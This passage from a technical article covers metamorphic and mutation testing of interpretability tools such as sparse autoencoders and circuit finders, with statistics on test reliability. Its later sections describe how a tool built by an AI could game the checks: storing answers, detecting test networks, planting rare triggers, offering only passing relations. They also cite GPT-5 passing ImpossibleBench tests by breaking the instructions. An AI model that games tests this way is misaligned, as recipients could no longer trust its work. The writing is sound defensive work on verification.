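- **RAVEL** edits features to change one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same.

The table gives some results from five runs of each benchmark on one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

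| Benchmark and setting | Mean score | s | Smallest difference that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 features | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

On one-feature sparse probing, single scores of 0.72 and 0.74 don't show that one SAE is better than the other, because the difference is less than the 0.035 needed to tell them apart. TPP with 10 features is much worse at separating SAEs. Its mean score is smaller than the difference needed, so a single run can't distinguish this SAE from one whose true score is zero.

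The noise also depends on the SAE. On published SAEs for GPT-2 and a Llama model, TPP with 10 features had mean scores of 0.021 and 0.017 and a standard deviation of only 0.003, so a difference of 0.012 would be large enough to count there. A tester should therefore measure s on each network instead of copying a threshold from another one.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives 2.27s with three runs of each SAE and 1.46s with five. The paper's figures, 1.6s and 1.0s, leave out the factor of √2. For TPP with 10 features on the Gemma SAE, five runs of each would lower the threshold from 0.039 to about 0.015, which is below the mean score. The extra runs don't take much compute. Running six benchmarks five times on four SAEs took about 40 hours on a single GPU.

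Using the same random seed for both networks can remove the noise altogether, but only if the tool then makes corresponding choices in each. A tool that picks hidden units at random by their number will pick different units after the tester renumbers them, even with the same seed.

### Tolerances that are too generous

Suppose a tool ignores the network and prints a random number between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of such numbers is 0.289, so the threshold is 3.93 × 0.289, or about 1.13. Two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by that much, so the tool would pass every test that requires a score to stay the same.

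The tester therefore also needs to decide in advance how large a change must be to matter to someone who uses the report. Suppose a change of 0.05 would alter which heads an engineer prunes. A tool should then pass only if the results rule out a change that large. If a score moves by 0.02 and the margin of error is 0.035, the true change could be as large as 0.055, so the test is inconclusive and the tester needs more runs. With a margin of 0.004, the tool would pass. Statisticians call this *equivalence testing*. It requires evidence that any change is too small to matter, whereas an ordinary test lets a noisy tool pass for lack of evidence that the score changed.

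Running many tests creates the opposite problem. At the 95% level, a correct tool fails each test 5% of the time, so with 40 independent relations the chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The tester can bring this down to 5% by dividing the 5% among the 40 tests. But if s is estimated from five runs, this raises the threshold from 3.93s to about 11.5s. If the tester knew the spread exactly, the threshold would be only about 4.6s. Testers should therefore run the unchanged network many more than five times before using a large suite.

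### When different answers can both be right

The tester needs a measure of overlap to compare circuits or dictionaries of features, since these aren't single numbers. A common choice is the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of parts that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 14, they have 26 distinct connections in total, and the index is 14/26, or about 0.54.

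In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how well circuits agree when the data change slightly. They repeatedly drew new samples from the same dataset and reran a fast circuit-discovery method on each. Across three language models and three tasks, the average agreement index was 0.561. They tentatively suggest requiring an average of at least 0.8 before reporting a circuit as stable.

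New datasets from the same source gave better agreement, 0.790. Resampling should change the circuit only about as much as new data does, so part of the instability may come from the resampling procedure.

Some of the variation comes from the model and its inputs rather than the tool. Méloux and colleagues also measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 for each input. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean, so connections do matter more for some inputs than for others. With the fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, and a better tool could remove that extra variation.

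A tool can also give different answers because several are correct. In the earlier two-unit network, where the output was 3h₁ + 2h₂, we replaced unit 1 with two identical copies. Each copy adds 1.5 to the output and unit 2 adds 2. Suppose a tool looks for the smallest set of units that produces at least 3.5. Unit 2 together with either copy of unit 1 is a correct answer. If the tool picks a copy at random, two runs agree completely half the time and have an index of 1/3 otherwise, so the average index is 0.67. This is below the suggested standard of 0.8, even though every answer is correct.

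Real networks may also have several equally good circuits. In one comparison by Méloux and colleagues, changing two settings produced a circuit that shared almost nothing with the original (an overlap index of 0.086). Yet the two circuits failed to reproduce the model's answer on similar shares of inputs, 20% and 19%. This is consistent with several equally good circuits but doesn't prove it, since both could be poor estimates of a better one.

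For SAEs, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two training runs will find the same features, given enough data, if four conditions hold:

- Both runs use the same design and training objective.
- Both samples represent the same activations.
- Training gets close to the best possible solution.
- There is only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its features.

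If one of the first three fails, the fault is in the comparison or the training. If only the last fails, there are several right answers. Suppose a model's activations are spread evenly over a plane. An SAE can describe the plane equally well with one pair of perpendicular directions or with the same pair turned by 45 degrees. The tester should then compare the planes the two SAEs found instead of the individual directions.

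More data helps separate these cases. For one SAE design, Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, but 29% did after 50 million, so much of the early disagreement came from having too little data. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem. They also cite work showing that features that change between seeds add little to the reconstruction and lie in the same small subspaces each time, which fits the example of the plane.

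As with the copied units, whether this is a fault depends on what the tool claims to find. Two different answers can both be right if it claims to find "a set of heads that is enough to produce this behaviour", but not if it claims to find "the heads that produce this behaviour".

High agreement doesn't prove that a tool is good either. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for individual examples of six tasks in five models, and counted a part as belonging to a task if it appeared in the circuits for at least half of that task's examples. The task's parts made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks (which process each position separately), but only 3.9% when they were individual neurons.

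The coarser circuits agree far more by this measure, partly because they contain many of the same MLP blocks whatever the task. Removing the coarse circuit for one task hurt performance on that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits for other tasks did, compared with 29.4 points for neurons. A stability test should therefore be paired with a test that requires different reports for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani also found that the circuits two discovery methods produced for the same task overlapped less (0.23) than the circuits one of those methods produced for two different tasks (0.56).

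### Feeding the tests broken tools

*Mutation testing* measures how well a test suite detects faults. The tester makes many copies of a program, puts a small fault in each, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign, and runs the suite on all of them. The suite's mutation score is the share of these faulty copies, or *mutants*, that it rejects.

The two faulty sine routines from the start can serve as mutants. The relation sin(π − x) = sin x rejects only the truncated series, so its score is one out of two. Adding sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 raises the score to two out of two. Some changes, such as replacing x + x with 2x, don't affect a program's behaviour. No test should reject those, so the tester has to leave them out of the count.

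For an interpretability tool, the mutants are broken versions of the tool. Replacing a network's weights with random numbers is a different test, because it changes the network being analysed, not the tool. Suppose a tool scores each attention head by how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls when the head is removed. The table shows the results of four metamorphic tests, with fixed limits, on five broken versions of this tool.

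| Broken version | Renumber the heads in layer 6 | Rescale queries and keys | Remove a head from layer 6 | Change the logit for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every head the same score | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Gives random scores | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Uses the raw size of the query and key gradients | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Labels the scores for layer 5 as layer 6 | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
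| Gives every score the wrong sign | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The suite rejects four of the five. The version with the wrong sign passes because a removed head should score zero, and flipping the sign of zero changes nothing. To catch it, the tester needs a network with a known answer, such as a compiled one in which removing a particular head must lower the output. The "Paris" test rejects only the version with random scores, which every other test also rejects. It may still be useful, so the tester should look for a mutant that only this test can catch, such as a tool that explains the wrong output.

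Chanin tested the SAE benchmarks in a similar way, with two broken versions of a published SAE. In one, he shuffled the decoder, so each feature kept its strength but got another feature's direction. In the other, he replaced the weights with random ones and kept the number of active features about the same.

| Benchmark | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
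| sae-probes, five features | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP, 10 features | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the scores on the top three benchmarks, because they use only how strongly features activate, not the features' directions. The shuffling may not matter to someone who uses features only as detectors. But an engineer who tried to strengthen a feature for legal language in the shuffled SAE would push the model in an unrelated direction.

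The other three scores, TPP, SCR and RAVEL, fell sharply. Chanin counts all three as successes, but the TPP result is less certain. He ran each version three times, and the TPP scores had spreads of 0.029 and 0.008. If these are standard deviations, his formula for three runs requires a difference of about 0.048, but the actual difference was 0.042. The differences for SCR and RAVEL were well above their thresholds.

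A score also needs a floor for comparison. The SAE with random weights reaches an accuracy of 0.744 on sparse probing, which could be mistaken for the result of a weak but useful SAE.

### Whether a better tool gets a better score

A suite that rejected every tool would have a perfect mutation score, so the tester also has to check that good tools pass. For SAEs, that check requires data whose true features are known. Chanin used a synthetic model that generates activations from 16,384 known feature directions. Some of the features form trees, in which a child feature can be active only if its parent is.

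He trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these activations, each with 4,096 features. To measure an SAE's true quality, he paired each learned direction with a true one and averaged the similarity of the pairs, where 1 means the two directions are the same. He then checked whether the SAEs with higher true quality also got higher benchmark scores.

| Benchmark and setting | Rank correlation with true quality |
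|---|---|
| Sparse probing, four features | 0.76 |
| TPP, 10 features | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 features | 0.60 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 features | −0.64 |

TPP scores at the standard setting of 10 features were unrelated to true quality. SCR tracked true quality well at that setting, but with 500 features the better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true directions and activations, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs even at the standard setting.

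Sparse probing tracked quality fairly well, but its scores clustered near the maximum. With 16 features, nearly every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate at detecting single features, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Another check, which works on real language models, is to score an SAE repeatedly as it trains. The SAE should not get worse, so its score should not fall. This is a metamorphic relation, because checking it doesn't require knowing the right score for any SAE. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and ran the benchmarks during training. TPP scores with 50 or more features fell for all four, and SCR scores with 10 features fell for two. The relation is less certain than an algebraic identity, because training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, which doesn't guarantee that the features become more meaningful. Still, TPP and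 SCR also did badly on the synthetic data, where the true features were known.

Of the three benchmarks whose scores changed when the decoder was shuffled, only RAVEL passed every other check Chanin could run on it. He couldn't test RAVEL on the synthetic data because it needs a real language model to edit.

Even the better benchmarks have trouble detecting small differences. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each and computed 34 scores for every SAE. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured only reconstruction or the share of features in use. On nine scores, a different variant won for each seed. That number isn't remarkable, since choosing winners at random would give three different ones 38% of the time, but anyone who tested only one seed would have reported a winner.

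### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

An SAE with random weights is an easy mutant to catch, because nothing in it has learned anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made harder ones. They fixed one part of the SAE at random values and trained the rest as usual, so the trained part could learn to work around the random one. There were three versions:

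- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which inputs activate each feature are random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

If the usual benchmarks measure whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, a fully trained SAE should do far better than any of these. The main results are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

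| Measure | Fully trained | Best version with a random part | Which version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | 0.90 | 0.87 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen decoder |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 | Soft-frozen decoder |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

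The conclusion is right, but the comparison makes the benchmarks look worse than they are, because no single version matched the trained SAE on everything. For example, the soft-frozen decoder did best on editing but scored only 0.66 on probing.

Chanin's shuffled SAE shows that probing and automated interpretation ignore the decoder, so freezing the decoder is also a poor test of those benchmarks. They measure the encoder, which was still free to learn when the decoder was frozen. The version with a frozen encoder is the fairer comparison. It scored 0.64 on probing, where guessing gives 0.50, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation.

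The soft-frozen decoder starts from random directions but can learn a good deal about real features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within reach of any starting direction is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵, but a direction can come fairly close to a feature without reaching it. Suppose r is a starting direction and f is a feature perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f also has length 1, and it satisfies the limit because its similarity to r is 0.8. Its similarity to f is 0.6, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

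This objection explains only part of the result. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, a direction could reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with such a feature, yet the SAE still scored 0.68 on editing and 0.64 on probing. With a completely frozen decoder, the editing score fell to about 0.56, so learning the directions does improve editing scores at this layer. At a later layer of Gemma and in a Llama model, every version, including the fully trained SAEs, scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on editing, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish them.

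The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, with three seeds per comparison. Three seeds can easily miss a real difference, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs were equally good, and "match" is too strong a word for the results as a whole. But the differences are small enough that a score of 0.72 alone is weak evidence of what an SAE has learned.

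Chanin's random SAE scored well below the original on all six benchmarks. None of its directions were trained, so this result is consistent with the other study's. Together, the two studies suggest that the benchmarks can detect an SAE that has learned nothing, but are much worse at detecting one that has learned to use random parts.

#### Good reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of total and active features, and counted a true feature as recovered if its similarity to at least one learned direction was above 0.8.

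When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200. TopK's result shows that the task was possible, so the failure came from the designs or their training. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where versions with random parts again came close to the fully trained one.

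It isn't clear how general these failures are. Chanin's 35 SAEs included the three designs that did badly, yet all 35 had an average similarity of at least 0.56 with the true features. He used different synthetic data, a different measure and the training settings recommended for that data, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that recovery depends heavily on the data and settings. Good reconstruction is not enough to show that an SAE has found the true features.

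Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three versions with random parts on the same data, run the same benchmarks on them, and report the gap for each benchmark separately. A recipient can ask for the same comparison when an AI system delivers an SAE, but should train the comparison versions independently, since a builder could make its own SAE look good by training them badly.

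### Whether the two tests exercise different code

Mutation testing is slow because the tester has to run the whole suite on every mutant. In 2025 software testers proposed a faster measure called *metamorphic coverage*, which counts the code that runs for only one of the two related tests. A fault in code that both tests run will often affect both outputs in the same way and go unnoticed. In the earlier compiler example, deleting an unused statement allowed the compiler to replace a loop with a formula. The compiler code that makes this replacement ran for only one of the two programs, so it counts towards the coverage.

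A test with low coverage can still be useful. Both runs of the sine routine execute the same lines, so the coverage is zero, but the test still catches the truncated series because that error depends on the input.

Interpretability tools usually resemble the sine routine. A tool performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the network's weights are, so counting the lines of code that run in only one of the two tests would give nearly zero for good and bad tests alike. An equivalent measure would have to compare the values the tool computes. It could count how many intermediate results, such as the gradients before the tool ranks them or the components that remain after each round of pruning, differ between the source test and the follow-up test.

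Such a measure would have to undo any renumbering or rotation before comparing, or every renumbering would look like a thorough test. It would also have to ignore differences no larger than those between runs with different random seeds. Someone would then have to use mutation testing to check whether the tests that score highly reject more broken tools.

The result would depend on the tool as well as the rewrite. Rescaling a head's queries and keys leaves the gradient with respect to the input unchanged, so the measure should be close to zero for a tool that uses only that gradient. The measure should be higher for a tool that ranks heads by the gradients with respect to their weights, because the rescaling changes those gradients.

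## How much a passed test suite establishes

A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of a correct tool but rarely a sufficient one, because some faulty tools satisfy it too. A violation is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass. A single violation proves that the tool, the relation or the test set-up is wrong, while a pass rules out only the tools that would have failed the test.

A tool can pass every test in a suite and still be worthless. For example, a tool could put a network's hidden units in a standard order, balance the scales of their weights, round the resulting numbers and use them to seed a random number generator. It could then report random numbers as the units' importance scores. Renumbering or rescaling the units would leave the seed unchanged, so each unit would keep its score. Replacing the weights with random ones would change the scores. The tool would pass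 tests for both behaviors without measuring importance. A third test, which requires the report to stay the same after an unrelated edit, would catch this tool, but other faulty tools would still pass all three.

### Wrong answers that pass

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) measured how often wrong outputs satisfy a relation. They gave three language models four kinds of task with known answers, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and checked 36 relations. One relation requires the answer to stay the same when the text is paraphrased. The results cover about 560,000 test groups, each containing a source test and its follow-up tests.

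| | Source output correct | Source output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation fails | 11% | 10% |

The source output was wrong in about 37% of the groups, and the relation failed in only about a quarter of those. A third of the groups that passed had a wrong source output. A model that gets a sentence wrong often gets its paraphrase wrong in the same way, so the two wrong answers match.

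The 27% is probably too high. One task was to name the relationship between two people or things in a text. Several answers can be right, but Cho and colleagues counted only one, picked at random, as correct. The figure was 57% for that task and about 21% for the other three combined. The models are also old (one is a 2023 version of GPT-4), and newer ones should make fewer mistakes.

Some relations rarely fail even when many outputs are wrong. For example, if one text implies each of two others, those two shouldn't contradict each other. The models broke this relation in fewer than 1% of groups, though 27% of the source outputs were wrong. When Cho and colleagues checked 967 of the violations by hand, only 62% were real faults. Most of the rest occurred because the program that altered the text had changed its meaning too much or too little. Even failures need checking when the relations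 are about language, because these relations are less exact than an identity for the sine.

A relation can also hold for reasons unrelated to the task. Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, tested neural networks that predict how to run an electricity grid at the lowest cost. Their 13 relations change the description of a grid but not the grid itself, for example by listing its generators in a different order. They also tested untrained copies of two published models, using random weights. Each copy got the same result as its trained counterpart on all 13 relations. One of the models passed four relations both with and without training, so those passes reflect the network's design rather than what it learned.

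Violations put a lower limit on the error rate, because two outputs can break a true relation only if at least one of them is wrong. If a tool is wrong on a share e of inputs, and the follow-up inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, then at most 2e of the pairs can break the relation. So if 10% of pairs break it, at least 5% of outputs are wrong. Passes don't put an upper limit on the error rate, because a tool can be wrong in ways that preserve the relation. For example, a sine routine whose values are all 1% too large never breaks the relation sin(π − x) = sin x.

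### What 300 passes show

If the tester draws tests at random, a run without failures does limit how often the relation fails. Let p be the share of all possible tests that would fail. One random test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester then finds the value of p at which a run without failures has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

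For n = 300, this gives a failure rate of 0.00994, or just under 1%. At any higher failure rate, 300 passes in a row would have less than a 5% chance. A quick approximation is 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Share of tests that fail | Chance that 300 random tests all pass | Tests needed for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Practically zero | 29 |
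| 1 in 100 | 0.049 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.970 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.9997 | About 3 million |

A fault that affects one input in a million will almost certainly escape the 300 tests. That may be acceptable if the fault is an accident and those inputs are no more important than others, but not if someone chose which inputs it affects.

The bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the tests. A bound from 300 random small networks does not extend to large language models, and one from 300 random rewrites of a single network covers only rewrites of that network. *PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) points out that one test in metamorphic testing is the whole group of linked inputs, so the bound limits the share of groups that fail. One of the paper's relations for the sine function links five inputs, so 300 tests of it would take 1,500 runs.

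Zhou and Poon's group also prove that dividing the input range into parts and testing each in proportion to its size is never worse than choosing tests at random, but the gain can be small. Suppose a relation fails for 2% of the inputs in one half of the range and none in the other. The probability of missing the fault is 0.0490 with 300 tests chosen at random from the whole range, and 0.0483 with 150 chosen from each half.

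The 95% is also not the probability that the tool is good. Suppose ten out of 10,000 tools never fail and the rest each fail 1.5% of tests. About 107 of the bad tools will pass 300 tests by luck, along with the ten good ones, so more than 90% of the tools that pass will be bad. A recipient who has reason to expect faults needs more tests than one who doesn't.

### A relation that nearly fixes the answer

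Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a relation for which passing proves much more. One example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 99, with arithmetic that wraps around so that 60 + 50 = 10. A function f is *linear* if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for every x and y. Every linear function here multiplies its input by a fixed number b, so f(x) = bx. The *linearity test* picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks the equation.

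If the test fails with probability η below 2/9, then f differs from some linear function on at most 2η of the inputs. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove this for bit strings and explain that it extends to other kinds of addition. Combined with the sampling bound, this means that a tester who knows no correct outputs can conclude from 300 passes, with 95% confidence, that the program computes some linear function on at least about 98% of inputs.

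Each number r gives an estimate of what f(x) should be, namely f(x + r) − f(r), which always equals f(x) if f is linear. The proof defines g(x) as the most common estimate over all r.

1. **g is close to f.** Wherever f(x) differs from g(x), at least half of the votes disagree with f(x), and each of those is a failed test. Since only a share η of tests fail, f and g can differ on at most 2η of the inputs.
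2. **The winner always gets more than two thirds of the votes.** The votes from two random numbers r and s agree if f(x + r) + f(s) = f(x + s) + f(r). Both sides equal f(x + r + s) unless one of two random tests fails, so the votes agree with probability at least 1 − 2η, which is more than 5/9. If the winner had only two thirds of the votes, two random votes would agree at most (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9 of the time.
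3. **g is linear.** For any x and y, the winning values g(x), g(y) and g(x + y) each lose fewer than a third of the votes, so at least one r makes all three of these true: g(x) = f(x + y + r) − f(y + r), g(y) = f(y + r) − f(r), and g(x + y) = f(x + y + r) − f(r). Adding the first two gives the third, so g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y).

The limit of 2/9 is there for a reason. The MIT notes give a function that rounds to the nearest multiple of 3, here on the numbers 0 to 8 with 9 wrapping around to 0:

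| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The test fails only if x and y both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, or both leave a remainder of 2. So the function passes 7/9 of the time, but no linear function matches it on more than three of the nine inputs. The theorem requires failures to be rarer than this.

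#### Correcting the remaining errors

The tester can also use the votes to correct the program's answers. Suppose a program should return 7x modulo 100 and is right on 95% of inputs, but returns 50 for x = 12. The tester picks a random r, say 30, and computes f(42) − f(30) = 94 − 10 = 84, the correct answer. Since x + r and r are both random, each has at most a 5% chance of being an input the program gets wrong, so the result is right at least 90% of the time. If the tester repeats this with 11 random values of r and takes the most common result, the chance of a wrong answer falls to at most about 0.03%.

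This *self-correction* also works against a fault that someone planted on a single input. If there were billions of possible inputs instead of 100, a suite of 300 tests would almost certainly miss such a fault, but self-correction would almost never run the program on that input. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) calls the property that makes this possible *random self-reducibility*, which means that the answer for any input follows easily from the answers for random inputs. Multiplication, remainders and matrix multiplication over finite fields all have this property.

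#### Which linear function?

A program that returns 0 for every input passes every linearity test, because 0 + 0 = 0. A program that returns 8x when it should return 7x also passes. The test shows that the program multiplies its input by some constant, but confirming that the constant is 7 requires another check.

Checking that f(1) = 7 would not be enough, because a program that returns 7 for 1 and 0 for everything else passes this check and about 97% of linearity tests. Warmbrand describes a better check, the *neighbour test*, which picks a random x and compares f(x + 1) with f(x) + 7. The program above fails it for 99 of the 100 values of x.

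Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof*, use a different check for programs that multiply large whole numbers by b. They require f(x) + f(2ⁿ − x) to equal b × 2ⁿ, which a computer can work out without multiplying, by writing n zeros after b in binary. To catch a program that is wrong on an eighth of inputs with probability at least 3/4, they use 96 rounds of this check and about 1,200 of the linearity test. A tester who already knew the right answers could do the same with 11 random inputs. (Devadas and Rubinfeld aimed for a simple proof, and say that others have achieved better constants.)

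### What interpretability tools lack

The linearity test establishes so much because addition connects every input to every other. Adding a random r to 12 can produce any number, each with equal probability. Rewriting a network, however, only produces equivalent networks. A tool could pass on every rewrite of one network and still be wrong on a network that isn't equivalent to it, because the relations don't connect the two.

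Rewriting a network also can't disguise it the way adding r disguises 12. The rewritten network gives the same outputs, so if the original is unusually hard to analyse, the rewritten one usually is too. Averaging a tool's reports over many rewrites doesn't amount to self-correction, because the tool may be wrong about every version of the network.

A tester can check that a program computes the right linear function because a single number determines that function, but no short list of known facts determines what a correct tool should report about every network. The linearity test can also draw numbers uniformly at random, but there is no agreed distribution of networks to sample from.

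Attribution methods such as gradients and integrated gradients come closer because they are linear in the network. If a tester runs two networks side by side and adds their outputs, the scores for the combined network should be the sum of the separate scores. The tester could therefore combine the network of interest with a random network R, run the tool on the combination, and subtract the tool's scores for R. However, the combination still contains the original network's weights, and a tool could find them. By contrast, an input of 42 doesn't indicate whether the user wanted the answer for 12, for 42 or for any other number. The combined networks would also be unusual, so success on most of them wouldn't show that the tool works on ordinary networks.

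Checking one report, where possible, can be easier than establishing that a tool is reliable. Devadas and Rubinfeld define a *checker* as a procedure that decides whether a program is right on one given input, even if it is wrong on others. The recipient of a reported circuit can do something similar by removing the listed heads and measuring the effect, without using the tool. This may show that a listed head matters on the inputs tried, but it is much harder to check that the report left nothing out.

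### When the builder knows the tests

The sampling bound assumes that the tool doesn't depend on which tests the recipient draws. A pass is evidence only to the extent that a faulty tool would have been likely to fail. A tool that gives wrong answers in 5% of tests has about a 1 in 5 million chance of passing 300 random tests that its builder has never seen. If the builder has a copy of those 300 tests, a tool with the same overall error rate can be built to pass all of them.

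The simplest way for a faulty tool to pass a test suite is to store the expected answers. The tool compares each input with a list, returns the stored answer if it finds a match, and otherwise runs its faulty code. A less obvious way is to treat a whole class of inputs specially, as SMACK did with large constants. SMACK's developers only wanted to save time, so this can happen without any dishonesty.

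Test networks are often easy to recognise. A compiled network has mostly zero weights, and a benchmark network may be tiny or perform a single task. A tool could count the zeros, then use a slow, exact method on networks that look like tests and a poor approximation on real ones. Networks in public benchmarks are even easier to recognise, because the tool can identify them by their outputs on a few fixed inputs. Rewriting the weights in a way that preserves the outputs does not prevent this.

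A builder who also writes the metamorphic relations can try 40 and deliver only the 30 that the tool passes. The recipient should therefore write down which relations such a tool ought to satisfy before looking at the builder's list.

Coding models sometimes pass the tests without doing the task. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating them. On one set of tasks, made from real problems in open-source software, GPT-5 did so about three quarters of the time. This rate doesn't carry over to ordinary tasks, where a correct program can pass, but it shows that a passing suite may be weak evidence that the model did what it was asked.

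Optimising a tool to satisfy the relations, even in good faith, can weaken them as evidence. Peng and Nair trained four grid models on transformed versions of their inputs, and the typical inconsistency between related answers fell in all four. But every prediction they evaluated still violated the grid's physical constraints. A recipient who checked only the relations would have seen an improvement and might have missed that none of the predictions was usable.

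### Tests that the builder cannot prepare for

The recipient can restore the conditions for the sampling bound by drawing the tests after delivery. After the builder hands over a final version, the recipient records a fingerprint of the files to make later changes detectable, and only then picks the random seeds for the inputs, rewrites and edits. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the tool, without internet access or files from earlier runs. Otherwise the tool could store its report on the original network, recognise the rewritten one and return the same report.

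If the tests are created after the tool is built, the builder can't store answers to them. But such tests don't protect against a rule that recognises a type of network, or against a very rare trigger. For example, a builder can make a tool misreport only those networks that give a particular output for a particular 20-word sentence, and no realistic number of random tests would reveal this.

The recipient can test such a tool better by editing the network they want to analyse. If the tool recognises the network and returns a prepared report, that report will not reflect a random edit to one of the network's heads. The tool could still correct the prepared report to match the edit, but only if its builder anticipated that kind of edit, so the recipient should use several kinds.

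The recipient can also plant mechanisms without telling the builder where or how, and mix in networks that have none planted. The recipient then knows the right answers, as in SoundnessBench, and can test directly for omissions. The sampling bound applies here too, and samples are small because planted cases take a lot of work to make. If a tool finds all of 20 randomly chosen cases, it could still miss up to 14% of such cases, at 95% confidence. Getting this bound below 5% takes 59 cases without a miss.

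Planted cases become less informative with reuse. A builder who learns which ones the tool missed can tune the next version to them, and even a total score helps a builder who can resubmit many times. The recipient should reserve a set of cases and share no results from it until the final decision. Even fresh cases may be easier to find than mechanisms that arise in ordinary training.

Code review can reveal triggers that random tests will almost never hit. A trigger that affects one input in a million still needs code to detect that input, and a reviewer may notice a list of fingerprints, a check on the number of zero weights or a branch that depends on a file name. Reviewers can also delete or disable unexplained code and rerun the tests.

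Code review works best on short, simple tools. In a program of 100,000 lines, a builder can spread a trigger over several functions that each look harmless. If the tool includes a trained model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a language model that writes descriptions, the trigger may be in the weights, where reading the code will not reveal it. It is reasonable to ask an AI builder for a short tool with no trained parts, even if it runs more slowly.

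Review and random tests complement each other. A reviewer may overlook an arithmetic mistake that affects a tenth of inputs, but 300 random tests would almost certainly expose it. However, a builder who knows about both will look for a fault that neither would catch.

### Exposing a subverted compiler

Code reviewers assume that the computer runs the program they read, but a compiler can change what that program does. Paul Karger and Roger Schell explained in 1974 how an attacker could alter a compiler so that it inserts a hidden weakness into the programs it compiles, and Ken Thompson made the attack widely known in 1984. The altered compiler also detects when it is compiling its own source code and inserts the same alteration into the new version. The attacker can then remove the alteration from the source code. Reviewers will find nothing wrong with that source code, but compiling it with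 the altered compiler produces another altered compiler.

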